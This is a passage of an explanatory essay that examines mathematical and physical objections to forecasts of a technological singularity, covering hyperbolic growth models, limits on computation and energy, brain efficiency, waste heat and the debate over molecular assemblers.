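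In 2026, *Science* published another article on the forecast, by Javier Birchenall. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, says Birchenall credits the 1960 paper for its modelling and early successes while also noting its failure. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, objects that this takes a tongue-in-cheek forecast too seriously. He thinks von Foerster wanted to show that a fixed equation is useless for predicting a society that can regulate itself, and to get people to act before scarcity forced them to.

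Good evidence supports Rocha's reading. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite. The paper itself proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control on births that would reduce the average family to slightly more than two children. Today's average is close to that, so the proposal matches 2026 better than the equation does.

Better data have not made the curve any safer to extend. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted population figures from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that a hyperbola works only from about 1700 to 2000, with a singularity in 2030. Before 1700, a much slower curve fits better. Yakovenko plots the inverse of population, 1/N, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that reaches zero at the singularity. Since 2000 the points have risen above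 that line, which means population has grown more slowly than the hyperbola predicts. He replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The current count of 8.3 billion already exceeds that peak, although Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the UN's.

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) identifies a more general weakness. Its derivation of von Foerster's hyperbola assumes that population size has only a small effect on growth per head. Near the singularity that effect is enormous, so the forecast relies on the approximation where it no longer holds.

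Roodman, working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a model similar to the doomsday equation to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, adding random shocks to represent plagues, wars and inventions. The model's output reaches infinity in 2047, give or take 16 years, and under the model, the chance that output never explodes is 1 in 10⁶⁹. As Roodman recognised, that figure leaves out the chance that the equation is wrong. He also noted that growth since 1990 had been slower and steadier than the model implied. The doomsday equation also had narrow margins of error, but it stopped fitting when people's behaviour changed.

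### Machines that shorten the wait

An intelligence explosion could differ from a population explosion because the machines that do the research can also speed it up. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI research, worked out an example in 1985, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord retells in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems take over making them faster. After the first doubling, the AI designers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

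The example becomes unreasonable long before then. The twentieth doubling, which brings computers to about a million times their original speed, takes two minutes. In those two minutes someone has to design, manufacture and install the new chips. The designers may think half a million times faster than they did at the start, but nothing in the example makes a chip factory run that much faster.

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, later showed that infinitely many generations of machines can fit into a finite time even if their speed doesn't grow exponentially. If the first generation takes a year and the nth works n² times as fast as the first, the generations take 1, ¼, 1/9, … years, which add up to about 1.64 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the times are 1, ½, ⅓, … years, and their sum grows without bound. In that case, more than 12,000 generations are complete after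 ten years, but the number never becomes infinite.

### What a singularity requires

Ord's paper explains which features of a feedback loop produce infinity. He begins by replacing kA^r with any function f(A) that stays above zero. At level A, capability rises at speed f(A), so a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the date of the singularity:

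t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite, capability reaches infinity at t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. With f(A) = A² and a starting value of 1, the integral equals 1. With f(A) = A log A, the integral is infinite, so there is no singularity, even though growth is doubly exponential and eventually overtakes every exponential. Ord suggests that such a rule could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises in proportion to log A because they learn from one another.

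In models of this kind, the gap between exponential growth and growth to infinity in a finite time is narrow. Replacing A log A with A(log A)^1.01 makes the integral finite, so A reaches infinity in a finite time. If ideas get even slightly harder to find, growth could instead be exponential or slower.

But these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain in capability immediately sped up the search for the next. Real AI systems improve in rounds, because developers have to build and train a new model before it can help with its successor. Ord compares this to audio feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the howl gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross the gap each time. Those steps are too short to notice, but a round of AI development may last months or years.

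Suppose that in each round capability grows by its own square, so that A becomes A + A². Starting from 1, the levels are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The continuous version of this rule reaches infinity after one unit of time, but the version in rounds never does, because a finite number of finite gains adds up to a finite total. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) argues that hyperbolic models of biological and social change also have no singularity in their discrete versions, which usually describe the real systems better.

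That leaves one way to reach infinity, which is for the rounds themselves to get shorter. Ord writes Tₙ for the generation time of the nth round and proves that a singularity occurs if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose runner has to complete infinitely many stages.
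2. The gains in capability, added together, exceed every limit.

The proof has three cases. If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds are complete by any date, and each has added a finite amount, so capability is still finite. If the second fails, capability stays below some fixed level even after infinitely many rounds. If both hold, infinitely many rounds are complete by a definite date, and by then capability has passed every finite level.

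Meeting one condition by a wide margin cannot make up for failing the other. Ord gives an example in which capability is multiplied by 2^A in every round and the nth round takes 1/n years. Capability grows enormously, but the times add up to infinity, so there is no singularity. In his other example, the nth round adds only 1/n to capability and takes 1/n^1.01 years. The gains keep shrinking, but capability still becomes infinite after about a hundred years.

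Generation time therefore matters more than the size of each improvement. If no round can be shorter than some minimum, even a nanosecond, a singularity is impossible however large the gains are. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Designing a successor to today's best chip-making machines could take decades, and improving the main training run of a model takes months. A model can rewrite the software tools around it within seconds, but he expects that kind of improvement to run out quickly while the model itself stays the same.

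### What may happen instead

Ord describes a likely sequence in which human researchers first drive exponential growth at their own pace. As AI takes over more of their work, each round of improvement takes less time and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds are as short as they can be, growth settles into a new, much faster exponential, provided each round still multiplies capability by about the same factor. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

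The middle phases could still be extreme. If the rounds never got shorter than a week, there would be no singularity, but at the earlier example's 10% gain per round, capability could rise a millionfold in less than three years. Such gains might be impossible for other reasons. Ord adds that running research at ten times its present speed would fit a decade of progress into each year and bring many of the same dangers, without changing the shape of the curve.

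His analysis also implies that singularities are harder to detect. Suppose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the next. If the pattern continued, capability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite on every date. A forecaster who knew only the equation dA/dt = kA^r would wrongly conclude that capability would become infinite in a finite time. Whether it does depends on how the loop behaves at capability levels that nobody has reached, so past data cannot settle the question without assumptions about those levels.

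### Infinities that do no harm

Some measures can reach infinity without anything strange happening. Suppose an AI system makes an error on 10% of its tasks, and the error rate falls by one percentage point a year. At first it completes an average of 10 tasks per error. After five years the figure is 20, after nine years it is 100, and after ten years it is infinite, because the system no longer makes errors. The figure follows a hyperbola with a singularity in year ten.

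Ord makes this point with the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of reliability. He compares it to the black hole that Karl Schwarzschild described mathematically in 1916. One infinity in Schwarzschild's equations was at the black hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came only from his choice of coordinates.

The comparison matters for AI because one popular measure is rather like time between failures. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, measured by how long they take a person. A system with an infinite "time horizon" would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests, but it might still learn slowly from experience or lack originality. Anyone who dates the singularity by fitting a hyperbola to these time horizons may therefore be predicting only when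 AI systems will stop making mistakes on that sort of work.

If capability becomes infinite on some date, its logarithm becomes infinite on the same date, so taking logarithms does not remove the infinity. Error rates differ because they have a natural end point at zero.

### The S-curve objection

Other critics think growth will level off long before infinity becomes relevant. Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, has argued that growth in nature follows S-curves, and that Kurzweil mistook the lower part of one for an exponential. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig similarly argue in their widely used AI textbook that earlier technologies grew exponentially for a time and then tapered off.

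The simplest S-curve is the logistic, which Pierre-François Verhulst proposed for populations in the nineteenth century. It follows

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/M)

where M is the ceiling. While A is far below M, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As A approaches M, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops.

The 2023 argument for dropping the concept of a singularity also relied on early data fitting both kinds of curve. But early data cannot show where the ceiling is either. Suppose two quantities start at 1 and initially double every year, one with a ceiling of a thousand and the other with a ceiling of a million. After five years they are at about 31 and 32, too close for a rough measurement to distinguish. After ten years they are at about 506 and 1,023, and the second eventually becomes a thousand times larger than the first.

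Ord replies to the objection that hardly anyone who uses hyperbolic models thinks they hold all the way to infinity. They claim that a hyperbola may fit part of the curve better than an exponential does. That part may be short in time and still cover an enormous range of capability, since most of a hyperbola's growth comes at the end. An S-curve is compatible with everything Good expected if its ceiling lies many orders of magnitude above today's systems, but if the ceiling lies just above human ability, there may be too little growth to call an explosion.

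Someone using the S-curve objection to defeat Good's argument needs evidence that the ceiling is low. Ord lists several possible ceilings. The laws of physics limit how much computing a given amount of energy and matter can do, but silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data may impose limits much sooner. An explosion could also stall because of a flaw in the AI that started it. Replacing the chips or the networks might raise those lower ceilings, as Kurzweil's history of computing suggests, but it may not.

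The history of world population supports the sceptics better than the S-curve does. Population stopped growing hyperbolically long before it neared a physical limit, because of a factor the equation left out. AI progress might slow in the same way if investors stopped paying for larger models or governments restricted the research, though that would not make superhuman AI impossible.

No machine can finish infinitely many rounds of design, training and testing in a finite time if each round needs some minimum time, and a finite supply of matter and energy cannot support unlimited computing. Kurzweil never forecast growth to literal infinity. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec that Ord quotes, he preferred the A log A rule because it avoids a vertical asymptote, and wrote that it was "hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world.

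## Physical limits on computation and energy

Physicists have worked out roughly how much computing a given amount of matter and energy can do. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) criticized believers in the singularity for extending Moore's law indefinitely, when the chip industry has never denied that the trend will meet physical limits. He is right that the limits exist, but whether they rule out any forecast depends on how high they are.

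### The cost of erasing a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer found the best-known limit in 1961. At the level of single particles, the laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state. Yet when a computer resets a memory cell to 0, the cell ends up the same whether it held a 0 or a 1 before. The difference has to survive somewhere, and it usually ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The Landauer limit is the least heat that erasing one bit can give off:

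k_B T ln 2

Here T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin (27 °C) the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) uses this figure as a benchmark for how efficiently a machine could learn. A colder computer gives off less heat per erasure, but on Earth this saves no energy overall, because a refrigerator has to pump the heat back up to room temperature. Even a perfect refrigerator uses enough energy to bring the total back to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erasure.

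Landauer showed that only logical operations that lose information must dissipate a minimum amount of energy. An AND gate loses information because it outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so the input cannot be recovered from an output of 0. A NOT gate loses none, because its input is always the opposite of its output. Seth Lloyd recounts in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that von Neumann thought every logical operation had to dissipate at least this much energy. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation using only operations that lose no information. Such a reversible computer could in principle run without giving off any heat.

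A reversible machine can copy information into blank memory using almost no energy, but Takahashi and Hayashi point out that blank memory is itself a resource. It has to be prepared, and it must be erased before it can be reused. The machine also has to dispose of errors. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, estimated in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020) that the field had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for conventional computing. With so little spent, the lack of useful products is weak evidence that reversible computing can't work. The Landauer limit therefore firmly restricts the energy efficiency of conventional computers, which constantly erase bits, but not of every possible computer.

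### Speed, storage and the ultimate laptop

Energy also limits speed. To perform an operation, a computer has to pass from one physical state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least πħ/2E seconds to do so, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. So it can perform at most

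2E / πħ

operations a second, or about 6 × 10³³ for each joule it contains. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't help, because each one slows down in proportion.

Hans Bremermann had earlier proposed that a computer of mass m can process at most mc²/h bits a second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram. Lloyd notes that critics faulted Bremermann's reasoning about quantum uncertainty, but his figure is exactly a quarter of what the Margolus-Levitin formula gives for the same mass.

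Jacob Bekenstein showed that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can store at most 2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits. A denser memory needs more energy in the same space, and too much energy would make it collapse into a black hole.

Lloyd applied these results to an "ultimate laptop" that weighs one kilogram and fills one litre, with its entire mass converted into usable energy. It would perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. He estimated its memory at 2.1 × 10³¹ bits by treating its contents as radiation at almost 600 million degrees. Bekenstein's formula would allow about 10⁴² bits, but only black holes reach that bound. A one-kilogram black hole is so small that it would hold 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits.

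Nobody expects to build the ultimate laptop. Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion, and he calculates that even with one error in every ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's total output. Even at the speed of light, a signal would take so long to cross the laptop that each bit could flip ten billion times in the meantime, so the parts would have to work almost independently.

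Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is more relevant. If each atomic nucleus in a kilogram stored one bit, and the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons did the processing, the kilogram could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. But if every operation erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts of heat, more than 200 times the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. A conventional computer, which erases bits as it works, would therefore overheat at speeds far below the quantum limit.

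### Today's machines against the Landauer limit

A brain that runs on 20 watts has enough energy for at most 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second at room temperature. A one-gigawatt data centre has enough for 3.5 × 10²⁹. To compare these limits with real machines, we need to know how many bits the machines must erase to do their work.

Frontier, the fastest supercomputer in 2023, performed 1.7 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second on 21 megawatts, according to *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023). A gigawatt of such machines would perform 8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Multiplying two 64-bit numbers and adding the result to a third turns three numbers into one, so these two operations lose about 128 bits, or 64 each. The gigawatt of machines would therefore have to erase 5 × 10²¹ bits a second.

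AI chips get more operations from each joule by using shorter numbers. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) puts the power of a modern AI chip at more than 1,000 watts. If each chip performs 10¹⁶ four-bit operations a second, roughly the peak rate of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, a gigawatt of such chips performs 10²² operations and has to erase about 4 × 10²² bits every second.

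For the brain, we can take Bostrom's range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second and count one erasure for each.

| System | Power | Erasures the limit allows per second | Erasures the work needs per second | Gap in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 20 W | 7 × 10²¹ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | 5 to 8 |
| Data centre of AI chips | 1 GW | 3.5 × 10²⁹ | 4 × 10²² | 7 |
| Data centre built like Frontier | 1 GW | 3.5 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10²¹ | 8 |

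These gaps are upper estimates of how much conventional chips can still improve. Real circuits produce and erase many intermediate bits and spend much of their energy moving data. Engineers who have to keep those circuits and wires can therefore improve chips by less than a factor of ten million.

### How efficient is the brain?

In *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Jacob Cannell argued that the brain is already near the practical limits for a machine of its kind. Yudkowsky had claimed that it fell short of them by a factor of about a million. If Yudkowsky is right, Cannell reasoned, hardware can keep improving for perhaps two decades after it matches the brain, and an intelligence explosion could compress those decades into a much shorter time. But if the brain is already near the limits, machines that match it will have used up most of the possible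 gains, leaving little improvement for an intelligence explosion to speed up.

Cannell gave three reasons for thinking that the simple Landauer figure is too low. A bit that must reliably survive thermal noise needs about fifty times as much energy. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, performs an operation closer to multiplication than to flipping a switch. And sending signals along wires or nerve fibres uses more energy than processing them.

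*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on the same forum, disputed the first and third reasons. It argued that a machine may need a lot of energy to hold a bit reliably, but no law of physics requires the machine to dissipate that energy, and thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. It estimated that a machine could multiply two eight-bit numbers with less than a third of the energy that Cannell thought a single reliable bit required. Cannell answered that conventional chips do dissipate the energy and that a machine that recovered it would be a reversible computer. He agreed that he should have written "limits for conventional computation".

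Physicists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed were also doubtful. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation came anywhere near the Landauer limit, because even nerves that carry very simple signals burn far more energy than the information requires. David Wolpert made a similar point in *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), noting that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send one bit along its fibre. This doesn't quite refute Cannell, who could reply that cells can't form machinery that uses less energy, but it does show that his limit comes from a particular kind of hardware and not from thermodynamics alone.

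Efficiency may also be the wrong thing to measure. One commenter compared brains to birds, which fly much further than aeroplanes on the same energy, but airlines still beat birds from New York to London because jet fuel is easy to get. Cannell estimated that if researchers understood what is still unknown about the brain, 1,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models) could run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network on one megawatt. That is one kilowatt per copy, about a hundred times his figure for the brain. Another commenter estimated that the electricity would cost $2,000 a year per copy and called that "nothing".

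Even if Cannell's argument is right, it limits only how fast hardware could improve after machines reach human level. Machines could still reach or pass that level. He expects "crazy transformative" but mostly smooth progress, leading to a singularity around 2048. He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether one AI system could improve itself enormously in hours or days on its existing hardware.

### Power for a superintelligence

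Stiefel and Coggan reach a much gloomier conclusion. They estimate the power that a superintelligence would need by multiplying four numbers:

power = brain's power × energy penalty × number of brains × superiority

One estimate of the power a superintelligence would need multiplies four numbers. The first is the power of a human brain, 12 watts. The second is the energy penalty, which is how much more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same thinking. The third is eight billion, the number of human brains, on the assumption that a superintelligence would have to outdo humanity as a whole. The last is 3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The result is 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about sixty million times the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. With one brain instead of eight billion, the result is 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of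 the United States.

Almost everything depends on the energy penalty, which they set at 2.7 × 10¹³. It comes from the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which simulated ten million neurons from a mouse's cortex in great biological detail. The supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to simulate one second. Stiefel and Coggan scaled this up to a human brain, compared it with 12 watts, and multiplied by 30,000 because the simulation ran that much slower than life. (Their inputs give a penalty about a quarter as large, which makes little difference on this scale.)

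The best reply is that a machine can do a job without simulating the animal that does it now. Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this. They accept that a machine need not copy every biological detail, but they hold that it would still have to carry out the same amount of computation, and they allow only a thousandfold saving. Here is their formula with other penalties:

| Energy penalty | To outdo one brain | To outdo eight billion brains |
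|---|---|---|
| 2.7 × 10¹³ (Stiefel and Coggan) | 9.7 × 10¹⁴ W | 7.8 × 10²⁴ W |
| 100 (Cannell) | 3,600 W | 2.9 × 10¹³ W |
| 1 (as efficient as a brain) | 36 W | 2.9 × 10¹¹ W |

With Cannell's penalty, a machine that surpassed one person would use about as much power as a large electric heater. A machine that surpassed all of humanity combined would use more power than people now use for everything, but neither Good's loop nor Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires such a machine.

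Existing AI is evidence for the smaller penalties. In January 2026 the computer scientist Tim Dettmers described how a team of five had adapted an open AI model to find and fix faults in real software, using 32 GPUs that together draw 32 kilowatts, at a kilowatt each. Finding and fixing faults is only part of a programmer's work, and others had already paid to train the original model. Still, the system does skilled work without simulating neurons in biological detail, which is hard to explain if intelligent work needs anything like the computation in the Blue Brain simulation.

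Stiefel and Coggan think superintelligence is out of reach of present semiconductor technology, but they don't claim it is impossible in principle. They suggest that engineers may need to compute with large organic molecules, as cells do. The human brain proves that some material can support human intelligence on 12 watts. Their objection is therefore about timing, despite the enormous numbers.

*Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* restated the energy objection in February 2026. It estimated the energy cost of running ChatGPT 3.5 at about $700,000 a day and called this a questionable return on investment. That cost might persuade investors to stop, but it is not evidence of a thermodynamic limit.

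### Have chips stopped improving?

A month before he described the coding system, Dettmers published the essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He works at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI and is known for getting large models to run on less hardware. He mainly objects that people who write about superintelligence forget that computing is physical.

A processor can work only on numbers that are close to it, and Dettmers writes that the resources needed to bring them there grow with the square of the distance. Smaller transistors improve arithmetic much faster than they improve memory, so memory now takes up almost the whole area of a chip. He says a chip that performs 10¹⁹ operations a second would be easy to make but useless, because no memory could supply it with data fast enough. Lloyd had found a similar problem with his computer made of ordinary matter. If it stored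 10²³ bits and read them one after another at 10¹² a second, reading them all once would take thousands of years.

Dettmers thinks GPUs stopped giving better value for money around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on one-time improvements, such as faster memory, special circuits for multiplying matrices, and shorter numbers. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers took two halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit. He expects gains from connecting racks of chips better to run out in 2026 or 2027. In December 2025 he predicted that the scaling of AI models would last "maybe one, maybe two more years".

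Dan Fu, who leads the work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied within days with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He argued that AI systems leave most of their hardware idle (Together AI, *Research POV*, 2025). Training runs often achieve only about 20% of the chips' peak arithmetic rate, and models in use often achieve less than 10%. He added that the models of 2025 were trained on older chips, so the effect of clusters with more than 100,000 of the newest chips had yet to appear.

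By Fu's figures, perfect software could make training up to five times faster, and could speed up a finished model that uses 5% of its chips' capacity as much as twentyfold. These gains are useful but amount to only two to four doublings. Some of the idle time also comes from processors waiting for memory, the problem Dettmers describes. Fu has shown that current chips can still do more, but the reply to Dettmers has to rest mainly on the argument that his limit applies to only one kind of chip. The two men debated the question in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Dettmers again relied on memory movement and Fu on unused performance.

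Even if Dettmers is right about GPUs, his title goes too far. His "never" depends partly on his definition of AGI, which includes physical work, and he doubts that robots for many household and factory jobs would be worth the money. But a machine that can't do physical work could still design better machines. He also argues that human intelligence has reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support two larger brains, and that computers are close to "the same limits". But digestion does not limit a data centre, and one running at a gigawatt uses fifty million times the power of a 20-watt brain.

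Other shortages have eased within a few years. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a discussion of Cannell's essay, one participant calculated that a world output of less than five terawatts (apparently of electricity, since total energy use is about four times as large) could run at most 250 million AI systems at 20 kilowatts each. The same participant thought chip production was a much tighter limit, because Nvidia made only a few hundred thousand high-end GPUs a year. By December 2025, Together AI was describing single clusters with more than 100,000 GPUs.

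Jafari and colleagues calculate a maximum rate of improvement from a site's power, cooling, memory and bandwidth, and show when that maximum alone rules out runaway improvement. This result holds only while those resources stay fixed. A company could raise its maximum by building another power station, so the researchers also propose capping power as a safety measure.

### Waste heat

As the power supply grows, waste heat eventually becomes a limit that is much harder to raise. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space.

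People use about 633 × 10¹⁸ joules a year, according to Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, or 2 × 10¹³ watts. The Earth reflects 30% of the sunlight that reaches it and absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, roughly 6,000 times as much. If human power use grows by a fraction g each year, it equals the absorbed sunlight after

ln 6,000 / ln(1 + g)

years. At 2.3% a year, that takes about 380 years. At 30% a year, it takes about 33.

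If the extra heat came from fuels, the Earth would then have to radiate twice as much as it does now. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so absolute temperature would rise by about 19%, raising the average surface temperature from 15 °C to almost 70 °C. Serious harm would come much earlier. Waste heat equal to a tenth of absorbed sunlight would warm the surface by about 7 °C, and growth would reach that level after about 280 years at 2.3% a year, or 24 years at 30% a year.

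Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the oceans would reach boiling point in 333 years if energy use grew 3% a year, and in 67 years at 15%, the recent growth rate of AI's demand for electricity. The 67-year estimate is too short because it applies AI's growth rate to all human energy use from the start. By their figures, AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. If electricity is about a fifth of all energy, AI accounts for 0.3% of the total and would need about 39 years of 15% growth to reach humanity's current energy use. Adding those 39 years puts the boiling date more than a hundred years from now.

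Changing the source of energy helps only to a limited extent. Zhu and Zhu point out that solar and wind power mostly redirect heat that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, while fossil fuels and nuclear power add new heat. But Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that, even with perfect solar panels everywhere, demand would exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth after about 300 years at 3% growth, or 61 years at 15%. When demand grows exponentially, even a much larger supply delays the shortage only a little.

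Several companies plan to put computers in orbit, where their heat would stay outside the atmosphere. A vacuum carries no heat away by contact, so the computers would have to radiate it. At room temperature, a surface radiates about 460 watts per square metre, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need more than two square kilometres of radiating surface. With collectors throughout the solar system, 15% annual growth in energy use would consume the Sun's entire output in about 200 years. To continue that growth, people would have to expand to new stars at an increasing speed. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the required speed would reach the speed of light about three decades later.

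The physics behind these figures is sound, but continued growth at a fixed percentage is an assumption. Nachtrieb and Smith expect that higher electricity prices and more efficient computers may slow the growth of AI's energy demand first. Waste heat also limits how much energy machines can use, but it doesn't limit how much computation they do with each joule.

### The room left before the ceilings

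We can estimate the remaining room for growth in computation by combining efficiency and power. Conventional AI chips are at most about seven powers of ten from the Landauer limit. If Cannell is right that reliable bit operations need fifty times that limit, the gap falls to a little over five, and unavoidable wiring would reduce it further. If people accept waste heat from computing equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight, which would warm the Earth by about 0.7 °C, computing could use 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, six powers of ten more than a one-gigawatt data centre.

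Together, these give a ceiling 11 to 13 powers of ten above one such data centre, without reversible computing or machines in space. Total computing could double about 37 to 43 times before reaching it. At one doubling a year, that would take around four decades. If AI somehow managed a doubling every month, it would take less than four years. Most of those doublings would require new kinds of chip or enormous numbers of power stations, and the physical limits don't show how quickly anyone could build them.

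Whether this allows a singularity depends on how much power a human-level mind needs. At Cannell's figure of one kilowatt each, 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts would run 1.2 trillion such minds, about 145 for every person alive, with no further gain in efficiency. If each mind needed a thousand times more power than he says, the same supply would still run more than a billion. With Stiefel and Coggan's energy penalty, it would run fewer than four.

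## Objections to molecular assemblers, mind uploading and an end to ageing

Molecular assemblers, mind uploading and an end to ageing would require advances in chemistry, neuroscience and medicine, not just more computing power. Critics have disputed both whether each is possible and when it might happen.

### Molecular assemblers

In 1981 the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed that machines could build complex objects by holding reactive molecules in exact positions, so that the molecules bond only where the builder wants. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) named these machines assemblers. According to the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, he expected them to bond atoms "in virtually any stable pattern". Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would help people to overcome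 disease, clean up the environment and live longer.

Drexler expects a tiny mechanical arm to carry out about a million reactions a second. If each reaction adds one carbon atom, a single arm would need 1.6 trillion years to build a kilogram of diamond. But an arm made of five million atoms would need only five seconds to add that many atoms to a product. The forecast therefore depends on machines that can build copies of themselves.

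Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that molecular assemblers could not work. A chemical reaction involves many atoms in a space about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across, and he thought an assembler would have to control all of them at once. The Foresight Institute quotes him as saying that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". He argued that real fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to let go of what they held.

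*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), published in an American chemistry magazine, introduces four letters in which the two men debated this. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes, which speed up reactions in cells, and ribosomes, which build proteins, work without them. They position whole molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are already bonded to their neighbours.

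Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he wrote that enzymes work only in water, and that nothing that works in water can make steel, copper or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that his factories would use conveyors and arms instead of enzymes to bring the molecules together, and that chemists already make diamond and metals without water. In his last letter Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction. He thought the reactions an arm could perform reliably would make "a very, very short list".

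The argument about fingers applies only to a machine that nobody had proposed. The claim about water was too strong, because the chemist Alexander Klibanov had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in almost dry organic solvents. The short list is a much better objection, but only experiments can show how short it is. Smalley also treated Drexler's failure to provide a strategy as an admission that the idea could not work. That doesn't follow, since an engineer may have no plan for building something that physics allows.

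### Heat, surfaces and errors

Richard Jones, a British physicist, made more specific objections in his book *Soft Machines* (2004) and in later essays. Heat keeps everything at the nanoscale shaking. Surfaces attract one another so strongly that small parts tend to stick together, and the atoms on a bare surface may rearrange. Tiny copies of ordinary cogs and bearings would face these problems. Cells instead use soft molecules that change shape and rely on random motion to bring parts together. Jones expected advanced nanotechnology to look more like biology than like Drexler's factories.

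We can estimate how serious the shaking is. If an arm has stiffness s, heat typically displaces its tip by

√(k_B T / s)

in any one direction. At 27 °C, an arm with a stiffness of 1 newton per metre shakes by about 0.06 nanometres, and neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are 0.15 nanometres apart. Its tip would be more than 0.1 nanometres out of place 12% of the time. At 10 newtons per metre this falls to about one moment in a million, and at 20 to about four in a trillion. Heat therefore rules out floppy assemblers at room temperature, but not stiff ones. Surface forces are harder to calculate away, because they depend on the exact materials, and nobody has built the parts to test them.

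The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), requested by the US Congress, first considered processes in which molecules find their own places, as they do in a growing crystal. The committee concluded that self-assembly can make materials and moderately complex devices, but that in its simple form it cannot correct mistakes. With one error per million joins, an object with a thousand joins is flawless 99.9% of the time, one with a million joins 37% of the time, and one with ten million joins about once in 22,000 attempts. Factories and cells overcome this problem by sorting parts and repairing faults.

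The committee found that the arguments for Drexler's proposals used accepted science but described "as-yet unrealizable devices". It could not confidently predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency of such machines. It therefore recommended funding experiments that would link the theory to something people could build.

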